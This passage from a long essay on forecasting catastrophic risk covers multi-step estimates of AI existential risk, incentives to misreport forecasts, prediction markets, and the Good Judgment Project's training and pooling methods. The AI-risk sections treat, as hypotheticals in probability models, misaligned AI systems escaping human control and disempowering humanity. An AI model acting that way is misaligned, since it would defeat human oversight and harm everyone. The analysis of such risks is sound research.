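Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that AI is very unlikely to take over most human work by 2043 because ten things would all have to happen. Their estimates for the five technical and industrial steps are 60% for finding the right algorithms, 40% for making machines learn faster than people, 16% for running them for under $25 an hour, 60% for building good, cheap robots and 46% for making enough chips and electricity. These multiply to about 1%. The other five steps are avoiding long delays from regulation, caution prompted by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. The chance of avoiding all five is put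 at 38%, which lowers the total to 0.4%.

The two forecasts concern different events as well as different dates. An AI system that designed weapons brilliantly but cost $1,000 an hour and had no robot body might meet Carlsmith's first condition, though it would not meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's standard. Their 0.4% is therefore a forecast about the economy, not an estimate of the chance that AI becomes dangerous by 2043.

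Both totals are also sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. If each step in Carlsmith's argument were half as likely to fail, his answer would rise from 5% to 29%. The same change would raise Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's answer from 0.4% to 12%, about 30 times as high. Theirs rises more because their argument has more steps and lower probabilities. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and a year after publishing the report he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

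### Steps that succeed or fail together

Yudkowsky calls the habit of reaching tiny probabilities by multiplying estimates for many steps the "multiple stage fallacy". The error is usually in the estimates for the later steps, because people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the early steps had happened.

Suppose a technology is either easy or hard to develop, and a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success. If it is hard, each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The correct answer is

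0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%.

The first estimate is nearly 30 times too low because the forecaster keeps using 60%, the chance of success before the first step, for every later step. Each success is evidence that the technology is easy, so the chance of the next should rise to 75% after one success, then to 84% and 88% with further successes.

A forecaster's errors can also be in the same direction. Someone who generally underestimates engineers may give each of the ten steps too low a probability. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but these compound when the forecaster multiplies the probabilities.

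Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. For example, they assume that a world close to advanced AI would build chip factories much faster than the world does today. But the steps are closely connected. They say that making enough chips would be easy if AI needed little computing power and nearly impossible if it needed a great deal. By that point in the argument, they have assumed that AI costs less than $25 an hour, which makes it more likely that AI needs little computing power. Their 46% estimate for making enough chips is right only if it fully allows for this.

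Allowing for earlier steps can also lower the overall probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that if AI were about to transform the economy, governments would be more likely to restrict it and to go to war. These are sensible reasons to lower some of the later probabilities.

Forecasters can check a multi-step estimate by estimating the same outcome directly or in fewer steps. Carlsmith added shorter versions of his argument for this purpose, as well as versions for estimating how likely things are to go well. The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk who estimated the risk both directly and in steps. Their direct estimates of the chance that AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, once someone has invented AGI, averaged 23.2%. Multiplying their average answers for six steps gave 18.7%. The small difference suggests that splitting a question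 into steps need not distort the answer much, at least among people who have already thought about the question.

### Routes that the list leaves out

A chain of steps gives the probability of one route to an outcome, and there may be other routes. For this reason, Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound. People might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

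*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's steps describe how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe, rather than how they would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this framing lowers everyone's estimates. In an online discussion, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter found a 5% risk estimate far too confident because it implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

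The commenter's arithmetic is right, but 95% confidence that a particular disaster won't happen can be reasonable, and people are rightly more confident than that about many disasters. Whether it is reasonable here depends on how many routes lead to this disaster. Carlsmith replied in the same discussion that not breaking a claim into steps can also mislead, because it can hide how many things must all be true. If every step is necessary, leaving the steps unlisted doesn't make the outcome more likely.

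People are poor at noticing that a list is incomplete. In an experiment published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked what share of failures each branch would cause. Some people saw the full tree, while others saw one from which the researchers had deleted several major branches. The second group should have given "all other problems" about six times the share that the first group did, but they only roughly doubled it. Car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

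An "other" category therefore doesn't protect a risk assessment if nobody has thought about what belongs in it. The experiment suggests a simple check in which a second group lists possible causes before seeing the first group's list. If some causes appear on only one list, both lists are probably incomplete. Engineers can still use a partial fault tree to decide which known faults to fix.

### Survival stories

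Some philosophers start from the other end and ask how humanity might escape. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which people could survive the development of AI:

- scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research that would make it so
- powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity
- people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals.

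Humanity is destroyed only if all four escapes fail, so the method multiplies their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier escapes have failed. If each escape has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance of working gets a risk of 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their estimates of the chance of failure differ only ninefold at each step.

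With this list, optimists have to explain why they think the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that obstacles or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must also be more than 75% sure that people would survive if neither did. Cappelen and colleagues think such confidence is hard to justify, and conclude that the risk is significant.

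But overlooking a way to escape catastrophe makes the estimated risk too high, just as overlooking a route to catastrophe makes it too low. Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* gives the example of a world with many powerful AI systems, some of them hostile to humans, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. If this escape had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, the risk would fall from 6.25% to about 3%.

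Cappelen and colleagues count a balance between rival AI systems as a form of human oversight. Dung replies that this helps only if people had such a balance in mind when they estimated the chance that oversight would work. He also doesn't think a fifth category for all other escapes would solve the problem, since nobody can estimate its probability without some idea of what it contains. The results with the deleted branches support him.

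Dung proposes using both methods. Stories of destruction leave out some routes to disaster, so they give a lower bound on the risk, and survival stories give an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

This is a good test of consistency, but neither figure is a true bound, because the probabilities within each story can also be wrong. Suppose the four escapes all depend on how hard AI is to control. Each fails 10% of the time in an easy world and 90% of the time in a hard world, and the two worlds are equally likely. Someone who treats the escapes as unrelated will give each a 50% chance of failing and conclude that all four fail 6.25% of the time. The correct figure is 33%, so a survival story can also understate the danger. The two methods must also cover the same event and period to be comparable, but Carlsmith's argument stops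 at 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years.

### Mean and median risk

Even people who agree on the steps can reach very different overall estimates, depending on how they summarize their uncertainty. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* starts from the survey in which multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. It then runs 5,000 simulations, each of which picks one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplies them. About half the results were below 3%, and roughly one in twenty were 50% or higher. The essay's headline estimate of the risk is 1.6%.

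Low answers affect the simulations more than high ones do. If four steps each have a 60% chance and the fifth has 10%, the total is about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% cannot raise it. Many simulations draw at least one low answer, so most totals are small, but a few are very large and keep the average high.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which comes from multiplying n numbers and taking the nth root. It is the wrong number for estimating expected harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a technology carries a risk of 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it carries a risk of 50%. The median risk is 0.1% and the geometric mean is about 0.2%, but the overall chance of disaster is

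0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1%.

If society developed 100 unrelated technologies like this one, it should expect about five disasters. Planners who used the median would expect one disaster in every thousand technologies. The ordinary mean gives the right answer here because, as with model error, most of the risk comes from the less likely case.

The geometric mean also depends heavily on how people express near-certainty. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, however high the other answers were. The essay avoids this by changing answers of 0% to 1%, which is reasonable but still affects the result.

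Another problem is that picking each answer separately can combine one person's optimism about the first step with another's pessimism about the second. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, keeping each person's answers together would raise the mean. The spread of opinion among 42 volunteers is also only a rough guide to how uncertain anyone should be about AI.

The simulations are more useful for deciding what to investigate. In the essay's model, the results below 3% differ from those above 35% especially in the chance that a misbehaving AI system would disempower humanity. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put that chance at 76% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group, and this difference explains most of the gap between their totals. Evidence about whether people could contain such a system would therefore help more in estimating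 the total risk than another survey asking for it.

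## Do incentives make forecasters report something other than what they believe?

A forecaster can reason well and still publish a number they don't believe if it brings a better reward than the one they do. Proper scoring rules are meant to prevent this, but they reward honesty only if the forecaster cares equally about the score after every outcome. That condition can fail if a prize arrives sooner after one outcome than another, or if the public checks forecasts only when something has gone wrong.

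A small change to the algebra of the Brier score shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has probability q, but cares k times as much about her score if it happens as she does if it doesn't. Her best report is

kq / (kq + 1 − q),

which equals q only when k is 1. If she believes the risk is 1% and k is 10, she does best by reporting about 9%.

### Rewards that come early

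Hoga and Lehmann show that ordinary impatience can have this effect. In their example, Alice leads a best-of-three match by one game to nil. If she wins the second game, the match ends and the forecaster collects a reward at once, but otherwise the forecaster has to wait for the third. Someone who prefers earlier rewards will care more about having a good score if Alice wins quickly. Their best report is

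G = (E + Pr) / (1 + Pr),

where G is the reported probability, E is the probability the forecaster really believes, P is the probability that the event happens early, and r is the discount rate, or how much more an early reward is worth than a late one. If E is 30%, P is 20% and r is 50%, the best report is 0.4/1.1, or about 36%.

A discount rate of 50% is high for a wait of a few months. At 5%, the same forecaster would report 30.7%, which is a very small distortion. But discounts compound, so someone who discounts by 5% a year values a reward today 63% more than the same reward in ten years.

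Impatience also cannot explain the largest disagreements about catastrophic risks, such as the 250-fold gap between sceptics and concerned forecasters on AI. If a forecaster believes a danger has a 1% chance of occurring, with half of that chance falling early, a discount rate of 50% raises the probability they report only to about 1.25%.

The temptation reverses if a question can resolve early only to "no". Bob, who is losing to Alice, could lose the match in the next game but could not win it until the one after. An impatient forecaster therefore gains by understating Bob's chances of winning. The same would apply to a question about whether a reactor will run for 20 years without an accident.

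Forecasts of dates shift too. Suppose someone thinks an event is certain to happen within 20 years and is equally likely at any time, so they give it a 50% chance of happening in the first ten. If a reward in ten years is worth 61% of one today, their best report for the first ten years is 56%.

### The evidence from Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus awards reputation points soon after the answer to a question is known. Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 of its yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 had answers that came on a fixed date, as with control of the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 had no fixed date and could be settled early if the event happened, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land route between Russia and Crimea before 2024. The analysis covered 202 forecasters who had made at least 80 predictions on each kind of question.

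When these forecasters gave a 25% chance, events with fixed dates happened 23.2% of the time and events with open dates 17.1% of the time. Differences in topic could have caused the gap, since many fixed-date questions were about elections, while technology and geopolitics were more common among open-date questions. Different people might also have chosen different questions. Hoga and Lehmann therefore weighted the forecasts to balance the topics and compared each forecaster's fixed-date predictions with the same person's open-date predictions, but the gap hardly changed. They estimate that an event with a 30% chance receives an average forecast of 32.9% if its date is fixed and 36.4% if it is open.

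The gap was smaller for unlikely events. For events that happen 10% of the time, Hoga and Lehmann's fitted equation implies average forecasts of 14.1% and 15.1%. The data therefore give little reason to think that impatience greatly inflates forecasts of rare disasters, at least in the short run. Half of the forecasts had horizons of 118 days or less. Hoga and Lehmann expect longer-range forecasts to be more distorted, which is plausible, but they could not measure this.

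### Impatience or a habit of expecting change?

Forecasters may also overestimate how much will change, even when they have nothing to gain. Many open-date questions are about whether the status quo will change before a deadline, so this tendency would produce the same gap.

Hoga and Lehmann respond by pointing to 197 questions that could resolve early only to "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on these questions tended to be too low, as they would be if forecasters were impatient, though the pattern was less clear. Hoga and Lehmann think it implausible that a mental bias would change direction when someone turns the question around.

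This check is evidence against a general habit of giving high probabilities, but not against a habit of expecting change. Someone who overestimates how often presidents resign will give too high a probability that a president resigns before 2027, and too low a probability that the president serves until then. Impatience would also raise the first answer and lower the second. In addition, most of the 197 questions were about competitions, where it is unclear which result would count as a change.

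Impatience alone probably doesn't explain the errors on events that forecasters rated as nearly certain. Even when they gave probabilities as high as 99%, the open-date events happened at most 90% of the time. For impatience alone to make someone who believes 90% report 99%, an early reward would have to be worth at least 11 times as much to them as a late one. Few people are that impatient over a few months, so overconfidence probably played a part. An experiment could separate the two causes by rewarding some forecasters as soon as the event happens and others only on a fixed date.

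Anyone checking such records also has to avoid the opposite error. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that forecasts of events with no scheduled date can look too low simply because of when someone collects the data. In 2008 the US Geological Survey gave one area of California less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 within 30 years, and in 2019 the area had one of magnitude 7.1. If someone counted that earthquake now but left out the areas that may stay quiet until their forecasts end in 2038, even perfect forecasts would seem too low.

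On Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts. Researchers can remove this bias by leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, as Hoga and Lehmann did. Forecasters could also give a separate probability for each year, so graders can check the years that are over.

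### Waiting to give the reward

As a remedy, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether an event will have happened by a fixed date, and to reward nobody before then. This removes the advantage of an early success, but it also discards information about timing unless the organizers ask about several dates. The organizers also cannot control informal rewards, such as the fame a commentator gains when a war they predicted starts. If the fixed date is 2100, few forecasters will care about the reward.

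For questions that resolve within a few years, a fixed date for rewards seems better than the alternatives. Organizers could instead pay more for later successes, but they would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. They could correct the forecasts afterwards, but forecasters who expected a correction might exaggerate more. Offering no rewards would remove some of the temptation to exaggerate, but also much of the reason to work hard, and reputation would still matter.

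### Judged only after a disaster

Public attention can distort forecasts much more than impatience does. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters face no penalty for false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* shows this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, most of them close to zero. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, while an "extremist" with the same information adds 2.5 to every forecast.

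| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's average error is about four times as large overall, but smaller on the extreme outcomes. Someone who studied only those outcomes would conclude that the extremist was the better forecaster. This happens only when events are hard to predict, because with good advance information the best forecaster is also more accurate on the extreme outcomes. A forecaster who always raises the alarm is therefore most likely to seem skilled when a danger is new and poorly understood.

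Graders can avoid the trap by reviewing, for example, every occasion on which someone gave a disaster more than a 50% chance, whether or not it happened. They can also use weighted scoring rules, which emphasize forecasts of extreme outcomes but still penalize a forecaster who predicts one that doesn't occur. Under one such rule, the best forecaster in the simulation had a penalty of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. In some simulations, however, statistical tests were less likely to identify the better forecaster with weighted scores than with the ordinary logarithmic score. Both methods also need many cases, which don't exist for unprecedented disasters.

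### Blame, rivals and employers

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Three years later, after a trial over the failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. Such a case gives anyone who later advises on earthquakes a strong personal reason to overstate the danger.

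Forecasters can also lower their forecasts to avoid blame, for example for a warning that leads to an expensive evacuation when nothing happens. The table applies the formula for k to a forecaster who cares ten times as much about one kind of outcome as the other.

| True belief | Report if disasters count ten times as much | Report if quiet outcomes count ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
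| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 53% | 1.1% |

Two experts who both believe a risk is 1% could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of about 90. Real forecasters probably don't shift their reports this far, because most people also want to be honest.

Hoga and Lehmann suspect that experts overstate risks more often than they understate them, because unexpected failures bring harsher penalties than unnecessary warnings. A regulator can demand strong precautions against a 1% risk without being told that it is 9%, so caution doesn't require overstatement, though people sometimes defend it on those grounds. If she doesn't know that the expert has already added a safety margin, she may add another.

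Competition creates different incentives to misreport. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) warns that contests in which only the top forecasters win prizes encourage people to take big risks. Suppose 100 contestants all believe that an event has a 10% chance, and the best forecast wins the whole prize. If everyone reports 10%, each can expect a hundredth of the prize. If one contestant reports a higher probability than the others, she wins the whole prize if the event happens, so her expected winnings rise to a tenth of the prize. One real contestant described modeling his rivals' likely entries and adjusting his own to beat them.

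Professional forecasters may instead stay close to the crowd, because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong with everyone else. Ten forecasts that agree for this reason may contain little more evidence than one. Paying forecasters by their own scores, without ranking them, would remove the contest's incentive to gamble, but they might still worry about how they compare with their colleagues.

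Organizations can also have an interest in a particular estimate. NASA could hardly have defended regular crewed flights if it had published its engineers' estimate of the risk instead of its managers' far lower one, and CERN told officials to call the risk from its collider zero. Neither case proves that anyone privately believed the risk was higher than they reported, and NASA's managers may have been sincere. An organization can get a reassuring estimate without asking anyone to lie if it promotes people who are already optimistic. A group that raises money by warning about a danger has an interest in a high estimate.

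### Why prediction markets struggle with catastrophes

Prediction markets seem to solve some of these problems, because traders who misstate their beliefs lose money. In a typical market, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and a "No" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If "Yes" costs 20 cents, people usually read the price as a 20% chance that the event will happen.

Market prices are a poor guide to what traders believe when trading means locking up money for a long time. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and believes it has a 60% chance of paying out. She expects to make 10 cents whether she waits a day or five years. Over five years that is less than 4% a year, so she would do better with a safe bond paying 4%. She may therefore not buy the contract,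 even though she thinks its price is too low.

The effect is especially misleading for unlikely events. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a market on the platform Polymarket about whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "No" cost about 96 cents. A buyer would have tied up money for most of a year to earn about 4%, so the price did not mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming. Near-certain contracts tended to look more underpriced the longer traders had to wait to be paid. Gebele and Matthes removed 48% to 88% of this tendency by correcting prices for the delay.

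Over longer periods the distortion could be larger than the probability being forecast. If traders want a return of 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. "No" could then sell for 68 cents and "Yes" for 32 cents in a market about a catastrophe that every trader considered impossible.

Polymarket and its rival Kalshi now pay interest on some positions. Maresca tested paying interest in simulated markets with AI language models as traders. Lengthening the wait for a payout from four days to two years increased the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Interest also raised the share of wealth that traders kept in the market from 17% to 62%. The results are encouraging, but language models may not trade like people, and two years is short for questions about catastrophic risk. Gebele and Matthes add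 that paying interest on only some markets could make prices in the others less accurate, because traders can hold both "Yes" and "No" in the markets that pay and earn interest almost without risk.

Paying interest on a bet doesn't help if nobody can collect the winnings. If a catastrophe kills the traders or destroys the financial system, a "Yes" bet is worthless even to someone who is sure the catastrophe will happen. After a less complete disaster, the bet's value depends on where its holder lives. An Australian contributor to *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* expects Australia's government to survive a nuclear war better than most, which would make a payout worth more to him than to other traders. He hesitates to bet, however, because the markets pay in US dollars.

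The economist Robin Hanson proposes a way round this in *Refuge Markets*, which is to let people trade tickets to a shelter. A ticket is useful in a disaster, so its price should rise when traders become more worried, and holders could then sell at a profit before any disaster happened. Hanson argues in *Compare Refuge, Resort* that prices would be informative as long as there was a substantial chance that the shelter would honour its tickets. But the price would also depend on how well people expected the shelter to work and how much they wanted to live in it, so it would be hard to turn into a probability of disaster.

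Two people can also bet by having the sceptic pay the worried person now, in return for repayment with interest if the world survives, so that the worried person can enjoy the money before any catastrophe. For small risks, however, it would be hard to infer their beliefs from the terms. If ordinary interest is 4% a year, a ten-year loan of $100 requires a repayment of $148, and a 1% chance of catastrophe over that period would raise that only to about $149.50. Doubts about whether the borrower will repay could easily have a larger effect.

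*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that even if the tickets worked, the market might drive out the people who are right to worry. Traders who overestimate the risk of a catastrophe lose money steadily, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens. The essay suggests markets on survivable events that happen more often, such as laboratory accidents or conventional wars involving nuclear powers. Traders would then lose money for either error, but someone would still have to judge how often such events lead to a catastrophe.

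Forecasts of fast-moving dangers can be useful even if these incentive problems remain unsolved. In Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus says that he learned about COVID-19 in February 2020 from the platform, which forecasts without trading, and cancelled a trip. Markets that pay out on disasters also raise a moral problem, because they let people profit from harm and could tempt someone to cause it. Aeon's *What is the real cost of betting on weather catastrophes* reports that Polymarket users bet more than $1.2 million on the course and political effects of a series of wildfires, and that one of them joked that so much betting would start another fire.

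## Do training, selection and pooling reduce the errors?

Forecasters with every reason to be honest can still be inaccurate, and psychologists have tested several ways to improve their forecasts. The largest test began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of its volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

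### The Good Judgment Project

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions to measure the effect of each. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, which covered 199 questions. Some volunteers received about 45 minutes of online training, which taught them to start from similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, while others worked in teams that shared news and criticized each other's reasoning. After the first year, the project put the best 2% of volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

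The table gives average Brier scores for the second year. The project added up the squared errors for every possible answer, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are double those in earlier sections. A forecaster who always answers 50% on such questions gets a score of 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
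| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) estimates that training, teamwork and recruiting better forecasters each improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that better methods of combining forecasts added 35%. The Good Judgment Project's best combined forecasts beat a simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. They also beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019).

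Training had a modest but reliable benefit, ranging from 6% to 12% over the four years, which is good for an hour or less of work.

Luck explains only part of the superforecasters' success. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. The reasons they did so well are less clear. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of the volunteers, found that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. But superforecasters also had a flattering title and able teammates, and they worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

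*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. Frequent updating may help much less with distant risks. Three months of news can greatly change a forecast about whether a prime minister will resign by the end of the year, but may contain almost nothing relevant to whether an engineered pandemic will happen by 2100.

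#### How far ahead, and how rare?

The questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. The gains were large within that range. AI Impacts cites a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But we can't infer from this that they would also be more accurate 30 years ahead.

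Overconfidence was worse further from the deadline, even on these short questions. When forecasters said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people who failed to update their forecasts.

The methods may help little with unlikely events. In September 2011, for example, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate at which such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as such a clash. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question and untrained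 individuals 1.31, the scores that steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% would earn.

The trained teams did not necessarily make a mistake, because events with a 15% chance do happen. An event with a base rate of 20% is also far from unprecedented. Superforecasters' forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest ten percentage points, so their finer distinctions were meaningful. This doesn't show that they could tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, and being able to do so would hardly improve their Brier scores.

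### Past cases, opposing reasons and imagined failures

The training combined several techniques, so the experiments do not show which of them worked. Researchers have also studied some techniques separately.

Reference class forecasting starts with the base rate, then considers what is special about the new case. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned it into a procedure for Britain's transport ministry in 2004. Past rail projects had overrun so badly that planners needed to add 40% to their estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

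The technique can move an estimate in the right direction and still leave it far from the outcome. Planners of Edinburgh's tram line first estimated £320 million, then raised this to £400 million to account for past overruns. The line eventually cost £776 million, so the increase covered less than a fifth of the overrun. One project can't show that the technique fails, since some projects can be expected to exceed even a good budget.

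In the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters could mark which parts of their training they had used for a forecast. AI Impacts reports that forecasts marked "comparison classes", meaning the forecaster had looked for similar past cases, had an average Brier score of 0.17, while the next-best technique averaged 0.26. But forecasters chose when to use each technique. They probably looked for past cases most often on questions that had good ones, and those questions may have been easier. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the technique helps with risks that have no close precedent.

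Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why one's own answer might be wrong. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People who wrote down a reason against their chosen answer became less overconfident. Writing down a reason in its favour made little difference, apparently because people think of supporting reasons without help.

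The technique has no built-in bias towards higher or lower estimates of risk. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance should look for ways it could happen, and someone who gives it 25% should look for ways people could prevent it. The XPT is a discouraging precedent because its participants read each other's opposing arguments for months and hardly changed their forecasts. Producing opposing reasons may be more effective than reading them, but the experiment on general knowledge can't show whether the difference matters for forecasts about 2100.

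In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method partly to make doubts easier to voice. In 2010 he, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tested it on 178 students judging a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did.

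The students' confidence fell, but the experiment did not test whether their new judgment was more accurate. If the plan was good, the premortem may have made their judgment less accurate. A premortem therefore seems more useful for finding causes of failure that a fault tree has left out than for estimating how likely failure is. Forecasters who have just imagined a disaster in detail may also judge it too likely.

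### Combining forecasts of small risks

Pooling several people's forecasts usually improves accuracy because some of their errors cancel out. Analysts ordinarily average the probabilities, but they can instead take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 0.111. For two forecasts, an analyst multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability.

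| Two forecasts | Average probability | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 65% | 65% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.001% and 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

The choice makes almost no difference for everyday questions, but it changes the answer in the last row by a factor of nearly 50, and forecasters of catastrophic risks often disagree that much.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability of the event is the ordinary average, 5.5%. The same reasoning gives the total risk when a safety argument may be flawed.

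The geometric mean of odds has often done better in tests on large sets of resolved questions. It suits groups whose members have similar views of how the world works but have different information or make random errors. These tests provide little evidence about forecasts that differ 10,000-fold, because such differences are rare on ordinary questions and the outcomes needed to judge between them would be even rarer.

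Each method can also let one extreme forecast distort the group's estimate. If nine experts say 10% and one says one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, more than 80% below what the other nine believe. If 99 experts say one in a million and one carelessly says 10%, the ordinary average is 0.1%, about a thousand times what nearly everyone believes. For catastrophic risks, the ordinary average seems the better default, because people mostly disagree about which view of the world is correct. But anyone who publishes it should also publish the individual forecasts, so that readers can see whether it depends on one person.

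#### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

The Good Judgment Project's most successful formula also "extremized" the pooled forecast, moving it closer to 0% or 100% by raising the odds to a power. With an exponent of 2.5, odds of 2.33 become 8.3, so a forecast of 70% becomes 89%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) points out that random errors pull an average towards 50%, because a forecast near 0% has much more room to err upwards than downwards. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the geometric mean of odds. Another reason to make the average more extreme is that forecasters may have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds and reach 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

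The same formula can badly understate a rare danger. With an exponent of 2.5, it turns a forecast of 1% into about one in 100,000. That would be right only if the forecasters had separate evidence of safety strong enough to justify the reduction.

Extremizing can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose a kind of accident has a base rate of 1%, and two inspectors each find a different warning sign that raises their estimate to 3%. Each sign has tripled the odds, so together they should raise the estimate to about 9%. Extremizing the 3% forecast with an exponent of 2 instead lowers it to 0.1%. The formula pushes every forecast below 50% towards zero, even one that is evidence of danger because it is above the base rate. A better formula would push forecasts away from the base rate, but nobody knows the base rate of an unprecedented event.

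The damage would hardly show in a tournament graded by Brier score, because very small probabilities all get nearly the same score, even if the event happens. A formula can therefore get the best score in such a tournament while making the group's smallest probabilities far too low.

Extremizing is open to doubt on ordinary questions too. AI Impacts reports one expert's view that later data made its success in the tournament look like a fluke. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the method adds a number that the analyst is free to choose. Researchers who fitted the exponent to geopolitical forecasts found best values from about 1.2 to 3.9. Exponents in that range would turn a pooled forecast of 1% into anything from about one in 250 to one in 65 million, so the result would depend far more on the choice of exponent than on what the forecasters knew.

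### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft, proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Analysts have used his "classical model" to study volcanic eruptions, nuclear accidents and melting ice sheets.

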